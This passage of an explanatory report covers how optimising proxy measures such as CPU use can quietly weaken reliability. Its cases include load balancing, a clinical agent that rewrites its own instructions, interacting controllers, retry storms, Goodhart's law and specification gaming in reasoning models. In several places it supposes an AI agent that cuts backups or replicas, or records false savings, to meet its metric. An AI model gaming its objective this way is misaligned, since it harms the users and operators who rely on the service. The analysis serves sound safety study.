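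A test on 100 dedicated servers shows more directly how CPU readings can mislead. The researchers raised demand in steps from 75% to 174% of the CPU allocation. Under weighted round robin, the slowest 0.1% of requests were already reaching the five-second time limit at 103%, and more than a quarter of all requests failed at the top step. Prequal had no failures at any step, and its slowest 0.1% took about 0.7 seconds even at the highest load. Weighted round robin kept CPU use much more even than Prequal throughout, so anyone comparing their CPU charts would have chosen the system that served requests worse.

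Google obtained these results on its own machines, and they depend on some servers having idle capacity that Prequal can find. Wydrowski and colleagues accept that equal CPU use can work very well if every server always stays within its allocation. Their experiments also give a reason not to rely on response time alone. When they stopped using the count of requests in progress, the 99th-percentile response time rose from about 148 to 178 milliseconds.

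Prequal's probes use CPU, and on the YouTube homepage each request triggered five of them. An agent told to reduce CPU use on the client machines could remove the probes and record a reduction, even though the researchers found that total CPU use usually falls slightly when Prequal is running.

### Averages that hide rare cases

An average over many users or cases can hide a failure, just as a one-minute average can hide a bad second. The 2020 outage affected about 15% of requests to Google's cloud storage service worldwide. GitLab concluded that its failure rate must have been much higher, because nearly all of its requests needed authentication.

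Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, found an example of this in AI agents that rewrite their own instructions. At Massachusetts General Hospital, they used a system called Pythia to find symptoms in 400 patient notes that clinicians had already labelled, using half the notes to develop the instructions and half to test them. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read each note and judged whether the symptom was present. Other agents running on the same model then explained its errors and rewrote its instructions for the next round. Pythia started with only the name of the symptom and ran for seven rounds.

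Pythia had targets for *sensitivity*, the share of notes with the symptom that the model finds, and *specificity*, the share of notes without the symptom that it correctly identifies as not having it. Pythia also tracked the *F1 score*, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right, and is zero if the model finds no true cases. When a rewrite lowered F1, Pythia restored the previous instructions and tried again. The table gives F1 scores on the test notes. The last column comes from a separate trial in which a "guiding agent" told Pythia to try a different approach whenever a round did not improve the results.

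| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first round | F1, seventh round | F1 with guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after COVID-19 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 0 and 1 across rounds. In the third and sixth rounds, the model found none of the cases, yet its accuracy (the share of all notes it labelled correctly) was between 95% and 97%. The published scores imply that only 6 of the 200 test notes recorded brain fog, so a program that always answered no would have had an accuracy of 97%.

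Pythia was trying to raise sensitivity and specificity, so a round that found no cases failed by Pythia's own targets. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed that failure, but no agent in the study was trying to maximise accuracy. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's summary for general readers, suggests that the system gave up sensitivity while chasing better scores, but the paper does not support this reading. The study is good evidence that an overall score can hide a failure to detect rare cases, but weak evidence that agents give up detecting rare cases to improve such a score.

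The evidence that rarity causes the instability is also limited. With six cases, a single note changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Cagan and colleagues say the damage was worse for rarer symptoms, but F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath and only 17% for chest pain, which is half as common. Automatically rewriting instructions is unreliable more generally. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran it 72 times, using six methods on four tasks, and 49% of the runs scored lower than the model did without optimisation.

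One remedy that helped was a "selector agent", which let all seven rounds finish and then chose the one with the best F1 on the development notes. It chose the first round for all three symptoms, in effect discarding the other six. For brain fog, the second round would have been a better choice, as it scored higher on the test notes (0.44).

### Guarantees that go unused most days

Sensitivity to brain fog could be measured in every round because the notes already had labels, but many system guarantees produce no evidence until an accident occurs. In the earlier replica example, a check at a random moment finds the single copy that the CPU agent chose working 99 times in 100. If somebody checks once a day and the results are independent, the chance of 30 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Three replicas would pass all 30 checks about 99% of the time, so a month without failures hardly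 distinguishes the two designs. The CPU saving appears on the dashboard within minutes, but it takes 69 daily checks to have an even chance of seeing at least one failure.

If outages are rare and last for hours, checking more often detects an outage sooner but gives no more warning that one is coming. A check run every second passes thousands of times in a row until the outage starts, then fails just as many times before it ends.

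Backups produce even less feedback. Suppose users need to recover deleted data once every two years on average, and an agent stops the backups. The chance that nobody needs a recovery in the next three months is *e*^(−0.125), or about 88%. A quarterly review would therefore usually show lower CPU use and no recorded harm. An agent that learns from results has the same problem, because stopping backups would appear harmless in most of its experience. A backup that runs every night can also be unreadable even though its CPU use looks normal.

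Failover, the transfer of work from a failed machine or site to another, depends on capacity that normally looks wasted. Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the reliability book, uses the example of a data centre with 100 server tasks that can each process 500 requests a second, for a total of 50,000. Suppose a company has two such sites, and each receives 22,500 requests a second at its busiest. Both are running at 45% of capacity, so either could handle the whole load if the other failed. An agent told to release idle processors cuts each site to 65 tasks. The sites now run at 69% and still answer every request. When one of them fails, 45,000 requests a second arrive at a site that can handle only 32,500, and more than a quarter of them go unanswered.

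Even a successful failover can affect users whom the original fault did not reach. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a power failure shut down workloads at a data centre in its UK region. Moving them to other zones and regions then caused temporary delays and raised error rates across the wider region.

### Drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish industrial safety researcher, described a similar pattern in human organisations. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge happened because pressure to cut costs had steadily moved behaviour towards an accident, not because of a coincidence of independent errors.

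Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People constantly try small changes in how they work. Managers push them away from the economic boundary, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from the workload boundary. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. If crossing it is irreversible, an accident may follow.

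Backup defences make this movement harder to notice. When a system has several layers of protection, breaching one has "no immediate, visible effect". How much one person can safely cut therefore depends on what others have already cut. For example, one team might stop a replica because nightly backups protect the data, while another switches to weekly backups because the data have three replicas. Each decision is reasonable if the other team changes nothing. Rasmussen describes the same pattern in the Zeebrugge accident. People in different parts of a shipping company tried to save money locally through decisions about matters such as passenger numbers, timetables and docking, and none of them could see the combined effect on the ship's stability.

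Rasmussen's evidence comes mainly from accident investigations, which cannot show how many organisations faced the same pressure and kept their defences intact. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the drift he described. The simulation shows that his account is consistent, but it is not independent evidence that the forces he proposed cause accidents, because the modellers built those forces into it.

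The account applies to software only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. An agent that minimises CPU use is under constant pressure to economise. It doesn't share a worker's wish to save effort, but it also lacks a worker's fear of an accident unless somebody puts the equivalent into its objective. It may also try as many small changes in an afternoon as a human team would in a year.

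Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people tend to adapt until they use up the extra room. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practise there, on the principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". For the CPU agent, this would mean tracking information such as the date of the last successful restore, which CPU use does not show.

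## How controllers that each meet their targets can fail together

Automatic controllers can together weaken a service even while each meets its own target. Each controller reacts to changes that the others cause, often within seconds. In the 2020 Google outage, for example, logins failed partly because the login service followed its own rule about outdated data.

### Feedback loops and adaptation graphs

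A controller works through a feedback loop, in which each change it makes to a setting affects its next measurement. For example, when rising load slows a server, an *admission controller* turns some requests away, which reduces the load. This is *negative feedback*, because the loop counteracts the original change. A loop with *positive feedback* reinforces the change, so a small disturbance can grow.

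Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating Adaptive Components*, introduced the *adaptation graph*, a diagram for finding controllers that will interfere with each other. Each node is a measured quantity or a setting. An arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B, and it has a plus sign if B moves in the same direction as A and a minus sign if B moves the opposite way. Some arrows are natural consequences, such as load raising delay, and others are rules that programmers wrote. The sign of a cycle is the product of the signs on its arrows, so a cycle with an even number of minus signs is positive.

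Tarek Abdelzaher, who co-wrote the paper, later gave an example in a tutorial (Abdelzaher 2008, in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*). A web server has an admission controller and a power manager. The power manager slows the processor when it is underused, a technique called *dynamic voltage scaling*. This raises delay, so the admission controller admits fewer requests. The processor is then underused again, and the power manager slows it further.

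| Cycle | Signs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Admission controller alone: requests → utilisation → delay → requests | +, +, − | − |
| Power manager alone: utilisation → speed → utilisation | +, − | − |
| Both: requests → utilisation → speed → delay → requests | +, +, −, − | + |

Each controller is stable alone, but together they form a positive feedback loop. Engineers can identify this loop before they build anything, because the check needs only the direction of each effect. The check doesn't show how quickly the service gets worse, which depends on the size of the effects.

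### A server that turns everyone away

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Users send 50 requests a second to a server that can handle up to 100. In a simple queue,

mean delay = 1/(capacity − load)

with capacity and load in requests per second. At full speed the server answers everyone, with a delay of 1/50 of a second, or 20 milliseconds.

The power manager sets capacity to load/0.8, which keeps the processor 80% busy. The admission controller admits only as many requests as keep the delay within 50 milliseconds, so it needs capacity to exceed load by at least 20. Together they produce the rule

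next load = 1.25 × load − 20

where the load can't rise above demand or fall below zero.

| Load | Capacity the power manager sets | Delay at that capacity | Load the admission controller then allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.5 | 80 ms | 42.5 |
| 42.5 | 53.1 | 94 ms | 33.1 |
| 33.1 | 41.4 | 121 ms | 21.4 |
| 21.4 | 26.8 | 187 ms | 6.8 |
| 6.8 | 8.4 | 592 ms | 0 |

After five rounds, the server answers no requests. Until then, the processor is 80% busy after every speed change and the delay is 50 milliseconds after every admission decision, so neither controller detects a fault.

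The load stays the same from one round to the next only at 80 requests a second. Once it falls below 80, the shortfall grows by a quarter each round. The server therefore copes with high demand but fails when demand drops. With a demand of 90, it runs at full capacity and keeps admitting 80. But if demand dipped to 79 for a single round, the load would fall to zero in about 20 rounds, even if demand immediately returned to 90.

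A power manager that leaves more spare capacity lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If it keeps the processor 70% busy, the threshold falls to about 47 requests a second, so the server can handle a demand of 50 but still fails when demand drops below the threshold. Setting a minimum speed limits the damage. If capacity can't go below 40, the load settles at 20, and the server turns away 60% of its users.

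The lowest capacity that serves all 50 requests within 50 milliseconds is 70. Neither controller can find this setting, because the power manager ignores delay and the admission controller can't change the speed. The power manager meets the working test for goal dissociation because slowing the processor served its objective but weakened availability, and it would have stopped at 70 if it had taken rejected requests into account.

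### Two energy savers that use more energy

Heo and colleagues' main case combines two policies for managing a group of servers. One switches off machines the service does not need, and the other slows the processors of the machines that stay on. Each policy saved energy alone, but together they conflicted and energy use went up.

A likely sequence starts when delay is well below its limit. The slowing policy reduces processor speed, and delay rises. The on/off policy then switches on another machine. Delay falls, so the slowing policy reduces speed again. The group can end up with many slow machines, which wastes power because each machine uses some just by being on.

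Suppose each machine uses 100 watts when it is on, plus 100 watts times the cube of its speed. The service needs as much processing as four machines provide at full speed.

| Machines on | Speed of each | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 800 W |
| 5 | 80% | 756 W |
| 8 | 50% | 900 W |
| 10 | 40% | 1,064 W |

In this invented example, a little slowing saves energy, but ten slow machines use a third more than four fast ones.

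Abdelzaher finds that the combined graph is still negative, but he classes it as potentially unstable because both policies control the same delay. Checking only for positive cycles would miss this conflict, so engineers who use adaptation graphs also have to look for quantities that two controllers share.

The researchers' remedy, *co-adaptation*, has one module control all the settings with a single objective. Their test service had three tiers: web servers, application servers and a database. The module chose the number of machines and the processor speed for each tier to minimise total energy use while keeping delay within a limit.

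They had no accurate model of the service from which to calculate the best settings, so they relied on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations that the best solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies. Here, the conditions require an index, calculated from each tier's load and number of machines, to be equal across the tiers. The module measures the index periodically. If delay is over the limit, it adjusts the most overloaded tier, and otherwise it adjusts the most underloaded one. It considers settings that bring that tier's index close to the average and picks the one that uses the least energy overall.

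Heo and colleagues report that co-adaptation cut energy use by more than 50% on 17 machines running a standard e-commerce benchmark when the workload was not high, with delay still acceptable. It also did better than either policy alone, whether slowing a processor saved a lot of energy or only a little. A busy service would probably save less, because it has few machines to spare.

Co-adaptation helps because it treats the delay limit and the energy saving as one problem. Other power managers have also kept their service targets. However, co-adaptation requires a single module with access to every setting, which is hard to arrange when different teams or companies run the controllers.

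### Retry storms

Even simple rules can interfere with each other. Many programs resend a request if they get no answer in time. If 1% of requests fail at random, one retry reduces failures to 0.01% and adds only 1% to the load. But when requests fail because the server is overloaded, each client that retries to improve its own chance of success adds to the overload.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for cases in which a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state that then sustains itself. Brooker (2021), an engineer, recommended the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and health-care researchers already knew of similar problems. He also noticed that its points about organisations resembled Rasmussen's.

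In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) then looked for such failures in practice. In a talk about the work, they gave the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Other programs on the machine interfere and cut its capacity to 600. Requests time out, clients retry, and the load rises to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

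The researchers read hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. They also studied one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures. The longest lasted over three days, and the most common duration was four to ten hours.

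These counts show that metastable failures happen at many companies and can be severe, but not how often they happen, because companies publish reports mainly on serious incidents. The researchers also had to use their own judgement, and they mark several cases as only plausible because the reports lacked detail.

The Twitter failure, which did not depend on retries, began when requests queued up and filled the memory during a peak-load test on a busy day. The software then spent more processor time clearing memory, which slowed the requests and lengthened the queue. The success rate stopped falling only after engineers removed enough load, and it stayed below its target until the service restarted.

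A retry policy can also show goal dissociation. It improves each client's chance of getting an answer but reduces availability for everyone, and a designer who had considered availability would have made clients wait longer between attempts. A single retry is a weaker example. It adds almost nothing to the total load, so a client designed to protect the whole service might still send it.

### How spare capacity prevents a lasting overload

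Huang and colleagues also calculate how much load a system can carry without risking a metastable failure. The safe limit is its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the overload. This factor covers extra work, such as retries, and lost capacity, such as time spent clearing memory. If clients may retry a request at most twice, each request can produce three attempts, so the safe limit is a third of capacity, but if retries are unlimited, no load is free of this risk.

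In the example with 1,000 requests a second, retries doubled the load, so the safe limit is 500. At 700, the server is above that limit and is what Huang and colleagues call *vulnerable*, meaning it works normally until something temporarily overloads it.

An agent that minimises idle capacity can make a server vulnerable without any visible effect. Suppose the load is 450, below the safe limit of 500, and the agent reduces capacity from 1,000 to 800. The processors are still only 56% busy, and users notice nothing, but the safe limit has fallen to 400. If a brief fault now causes every client to retry, the load rises to 900 and can stay there after the fault ends.

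Many operators knowingly accept this risk because vulnerable systems are much cheaper to run. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them, but the database is overloaded if the cache fails. Staying under the safe limit can mean leaving most of the capacity idle. One database cluster in the study recovered by itself from a large spike because it normally ran at 10–30% of capacity.

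The limit also explains why recovery is difficult. In the retry example, reducing user demand from 700 to 600 would not help, because retries would still double it to 1,200. Demand has to fall below 500. Engineers rarely know this number during an outage, and some ended up rebooting servers. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes working it out in advance, using queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable.

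### Components that stop each other from recovering

Overload is only one form of metastable failure. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for the structure that makes these failures possible. They measure each component's distance from its good states. For a server, this could be the number of waiting requests beyond what it can process in one step. A component's own actions never increase its distance. A *metastable fault* is a cycle in which each component can take an action that increases the next one's distance, or fails to reduce it when it is above zero.

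In the retry storm, the client program lengthens the server's queue by retrying, and the server wastes time on retries of requests it has already answered. In a simulation, the server could process 35 requests per step and received 30 new ones, and the client retried after every four steps without an answer. The system recovered from a small surge, but after a large one the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30.

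They prove that, under their assumptions about how components behave, every metastable failure requires such a fault. Such a fault does not always cause one, because the system can still recover if the helpful actions happen first. In the retry storm, clients can wait longer after each failed attempt, which gives the server time to clear its queue. The server can also keep retries in a separate queue and answer new requests first, which avoids the extra waiting.

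This approach covers failures that look different from a retry storm. At a large gaming platform, a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal called a *heartbeat*. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep too, and because waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, even fewer were active. The new servers were overloaded as soon as they woke. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

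The researchers propose delaying the sleep command until the replacements are running. If a server takes 60 seconds to wake and the manager waits 10 seconds for a heartbeat, the delay must be longer than 70 seconds. They prove this works for a simplified model of the cluster, in which overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. During the delay, the cluster may run more servers than its minimum, so an agent told to cut CPU use would have a reason to shorten the delay.

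Some cycles involve variables that designers rarely model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident that began when air conditioning failed and a server overheated. A thermal manager put the server to sleep to cool it. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, so it overheated again. The two programs interacted through the server's temperature, which an adaptation graph would include only if its designer had thought to add it.

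### When local improvement serves the whole

Controllers do not always need a central module to work well together. Game theorists have identified one condition under which agents that pursue their own objectives are sure to improve something shared. In an *exact potential game*, there is a single function *Φ* of everyone's actions such that, whenever one agent *i* changes its action from *a* to *a′* and the others keep theirs, the change in its own cost is the same as the change in *Φ*:

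*cᵢ(a′)* − *cᵢ(a)* = *Φ(a′)* − *Φ(a)*

If the agents take turns and each changes its action only to reduce its cost, *Φ* falls with each change. The agents can't return to an earlier combination of actions, because *Φ* would have to rise to its earlier value. Since the number of possible actions is finite, they must eventually stop.

Akbar, Waqas and Ullah (2026), in *Agentic Fog*, apply this idea to fog computing, which handles requests on many small machines near the users. An agent on each machine makes decisions such as how to cache data and route requests. The shared objective is *αL* + *βC* + *γR*, where *L* is delay, *C* is resource use and *R* is the risk of unreliable service. Each agent chooses the action that it expects to reduce this total the most. They claim that the agents reach a stable state even if they act at different times and some machines fail permanently, as long as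 the others stay connected and keep their shared memory. They tested the system only in simulation. The guarantee also depends on how accurately each agent estimates its effect on the total, since it sees only part of the system.

Agents that consistently converge may still converge on the wrong arrangement. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* can each be zero or any positive number. If *γ* is zero, the game still has a potential function and the agents still converge, but on an arrangement that ignores reliability. Even when *γ* is positive, reliability enters only as a penalty.

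In the simplest case, two agents each minimise CPU use on their own machines, and neither affects the other's. Total CPU use is then an exact potential function, because any saving by one agent reduces the total by the same amount. The agents' objectives are fully compatible, but the agents minimise the total by switching everything off. The shared function therefore has to match the system's purpose as well as the agents' objectives.

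If an agent can also move work to the other's machines, total CPU use is no longer a potential function. Moving a job that needs 2 cores cuts the agent's own use by 2 cores but leaves the total unchanged. The agents could pass the job back and forth indefinitely, each recording a saving whenever it hands the job over.

Even a well-chosen potential function can leave agents stuck. Suppose a service and its database run at an old site with a delay of 20 milliseconds. Moving both to a new site would cut the delay to 5 milliseconds, but moving only one would raise it to 60. If a different agent controls each move, and both try to reduce the delay, the service and database will stay at the old site.

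### Dividing requirements among agents

Another way to coordinate agents is to give each one its own requirement. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) ask when this works for agents that share control of one system. They model the system as a network of states. At each step, a scheduler picks one agent at random, and that agent chooses the next state. No agent knows the others' requirements in advance.

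Their answer depends on whether a requirement is about *safety* or *liveness*. A safety requirement means something bad never happens, so one wrong step can break it for good. A liveness requirement means something good eventually happens, so an agent can still meet it whatever has happened so far. Any requirement of the kind they study combines a safety part and a liveness part.

Agents can't guarantee safety separately. If one agent must avoid a state and another sometimes chooses it, the second agent will sooner or later get a turn and enter that state. Avni and colleagues therefore have every agent share which actions are safe for its own requirement. The agent whose turn it is must then pick an action that is safe for all of them. This works only if, whenever each agent could still meet its own requirement, there is also a way to meet all the requirements together. Otherwise the agents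 might reach a point where no action is safe for everyone.

Liveness requirements allow more independence. In an example from Avni and colleagues, a robot has to visit both ends of an office, and a different agent is responsible for each end. If the agents strictly alternate, the robot can step back and forth in the middle forever. If the scheduler picks an agent at random each time, the robot reaches both ends with probability 1, because each agent eventually gets enough turns in a row.

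Taking turns at random is not always enough, however. An agent acting alone can meet its requirement by visiting its target at longer and longer intervals, but those visits may stop once it shares control. The agents therefore have to follow a convention, a rule they agree on before they know the system or the requirements. The table shows what different requirements need, with examples from a storage service.

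| Requirement | Example | Coordination needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | Never delete the last copy of a record | Agents share their safe actions at every step |
| Keep returning to a good state | Keep completing backups | No messages, but each agent's expected time to reach its good state must have a fixed upper limit |
| Eventually stay out of bad states | Stop moving data between machines at some point | Each agent guesses a route that suits everyone, makes a new guess when another agent departs from it, and knows when it had a turn |
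| Combinations of the previous two | Keep completing backups and eventually stop moving data | As above, but each agent guesses a policy for every agent and knows whose turn it was |

Most guarantees that users care about belong in the first row. "Backups will continue to complete" is a liveness requirement, but it allows a gap of ten years between backups. Once an operator adds a deadline, such as a backup every 24 hours, it becomes a safety requirement, because a single missed deadline breaks it. Limits on response time or monthly downtime are safety requirements for the same reason. Agents that divide up these guarantees therefore have to communicate while they work.

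The agents may also take a very long time to agree. Avni and colleagues expect their method's settling time to grow exponentially with the size of the system, and leave faster methods to future work.

The model also lets only one agent act at a time, whereas real controllers often act simultaneously. Suppose a service has three replicas and must keep at least two. Two agents check at the same moment, each sees three running, and each stops a different one. Either action would have been safe alone, but together they leave only one replica. To prevent this, the agents need a lock or a similar mechanism that makes one wait for the other.

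Sharing safe actions also can't protect a requirement, such as durability, that nobody has given to any agent.

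## How stronger optimisation changes the outcome

An agent becomes a stronger optimiser when it compares more candidates, trains for longer or runs on a more capable model, and it then usually finds larger CPU savings. Whether the service also benefits depends mainly on how wrong the agent's measure can be in extreme cases, and on what the agent does when it runs out of harmless savings.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

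*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

| Variant | What happens | CPU example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score | The configuration with the lowest CPU reading owes part of its lead to a quiet minute during the test. |
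| Extremal | The search reaches scores outside the range where people observed the relationship | Going from ten replicas to four did no harm, so the agent carries on and removes the last spare. |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal in the way the correlation suggested | Well-written services tend to have low CPU readings, so the agent caps the processor, which lowers the reading but leaves the code as slow as before. |
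| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal reacts to the measure | A team whose budget depends on its CPU reading moves its jobs to another team's machines. |

The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law can occur even when an agent only chooses among existing options. The causal variant requires an agent that intervenes in the system, and the adversarial variant requires a second party. An agent that controls live servers is exposed to all four, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that they often occur together.

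They regard the regressional variant as unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the top scores. It is also the easiest to correct, according to Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, because Bayes' theorem shows how far to discount a high score. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. Readings taken on calmer days would not reveal the fault.

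### When a harder search helps

Suppose an agent tests many configurations of a service and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the configuration's true value *V* plus an error *X*. *V* and *X* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and about two thirds of its values between −1 and 1.

True value and error vary by the same amount here, so on average each makes up half of any high score. The best of 100 configurations has an expected score of about 3.55 and an expected true value of about 1.77. The best of 10,000 has an expected score of 5.45 and an expected true value of 2.72. The larger search picks up more error, but it also finds a better configuration. Returns diminish, since testing 100 times as many configurations adds less than 1 to the expected true value.

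This result depends on the *tail* of the error's distribution, which describes how likely very large errors are. A normal distribution has a light tail. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large. A record score then probably comes from a very large error, and is almost no evidence about the true value.

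As a rough illustration, suppose the score is exact for 999 of every 1,000 configurations. The remaining one breaks the CPU sensor, which adds a false saving of between 10 and 1,000, with every size equally likely.

| Configurations tested | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with a rare broken sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
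| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.01 |

If the agent tests 100 configurations, there is a 90% chance that none breaks the sensor, in which case the agent finds the best one. If it tests 10,000, about ten break the sensor, and the agent picks the one with the largest false saving, whose true value is no better than average. Searching a million configurations would start to help again because these false savings have a maximum, unlike a heavy-tailed error.

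### Conditions on the error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when the gain disappears. In their model, an agent accepts any option whose score *V* + *X* is at least *t*, and *t* keeps rising. The expected true value of the accepted options returns to the average of *V*, as if the agent had chosen at random, if:

1. *V* and *X* are independent, and *V* has a finite average;
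2. *X* is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level; and
3. *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail than *X*, so that *tᵖ* Pr(*V* > *t*)/Pr(*X* > *t*) tends to zero for some *p* > 1.

They also prove that the expected true value *V* can grow without limit as *t* rises. This happens when *V* is independent of the error *X* and has a finite average and no upper limit, and Pr(*X* > *t* + 1)/Pr(*X* > *t*) tends to zero, as it does for normal errors.

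In some cases between these two results, a harder search neither helps nor harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponentially distributed error, the expected true value rises to a plateau as the search gets harder, which they call *weak* Goodhart. With a power-law error, whose probability falls as a fixed power of its size, the expected true value rises at first and then drops back to its average. They call this *strong* Goodhart because more searching does harm after a certain point.

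The outcome can be much worse if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected true value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance for every true value. This happens because the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. A server might behave similarly if the configurations that overload it also stop its monitoring program from reporting.

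A lighter tail in the error does not always help either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. As the threshold *m* rises, the expected true value falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where a larger *b* means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected true value to a quarter if *b* is 3, but to a sixteenth if *b* is 5. Knowing how heavy the error's tail is is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

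### Can anyone find the safe range in advance?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues claim that developers cannot know beforehand how far they can safely optimise. They reason that if nobody can fully formalise a developer's intent, nobody can know the tail of the error either. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

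Maier and colleagues say that avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have a lighter tail than the goal. This is stricter than the mathematics, because the favourable result that Kwa and colleagues prove holds even if the goal has the lighter tail. Maier and colleagues do acknowledge that the results they rely on cover only specific families of distributions.

People can also judge outcomes without a formula for the goal. An operator can take a sample of configurations, send each one real traffic, restore a backup, and compare the results with the CPU scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model. For random text, the distribution was roughly normal for one reward model but ambiguous for the other. These results suggest light-tailed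 errors but do not prove them, because the researchers measured the whole score, not the error within it. They also expect real errors to depend on the true value, whereas their favourable result requires errors to be independent of it.

A more basic weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare errors. In the broken-sensor example, an operator who checks 100 configurations has a 90% chance of finding that every score is exact. A search of 10,000 configurations would still almost certainly pick a false saving.

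A high correlation between the measure and the goal is not enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors have thick tails, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation. A correlation of 0.99 would justify selecting the top 14% but no fewer, and selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. In the example with normal errors, choosing the best of 10,000 works well even though *ρ* is about 0.71, for which the formula gives 100% and so rules out any selection. The formula is therefore useful only to someone who already knows something about the tail of the error distribution.

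El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much it changes its user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure gave a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that even with a correlation of 0.8, choosing the highest-scoring version can give far less satisfaction than the best version would.

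The CPU agent cannot save more than 100% of current use, so a program can reject any larger reported saving. The harm has no comparable limit, since losing every copy of the data could cost far more than the processors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, more speculatively, that when the measure has no long tail, the error's tail comes from the worst outcomes for the goal. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about requirements left out of an objective.

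Maier and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong for a single service, where operators can list and test most of the guarantees. It is more convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose users want many things that nobody has listed. Even there, uncertainty about where the safe range ends does not show that strong Goodhart is the default. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the tails of real measures as an open question and call for studies to measure them.

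### Reasoning models

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested in four domains whether more capable systems game their objectives more. According to a summary in *CHEATBENCH* by Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), they found that stronger optimisation can raise the proxy reward while lowering performance on the intended objective. The drop was sometimes abrupt, as in extremal Goodhart. Those agents learned only from a reward, whereas a language model can also read instructions and may infer what its user wants.

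Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models usually acquire this ability through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results such as a correct proof or working code. The researchers count any unintended action that scores highly on the evaluation as specification gaming.

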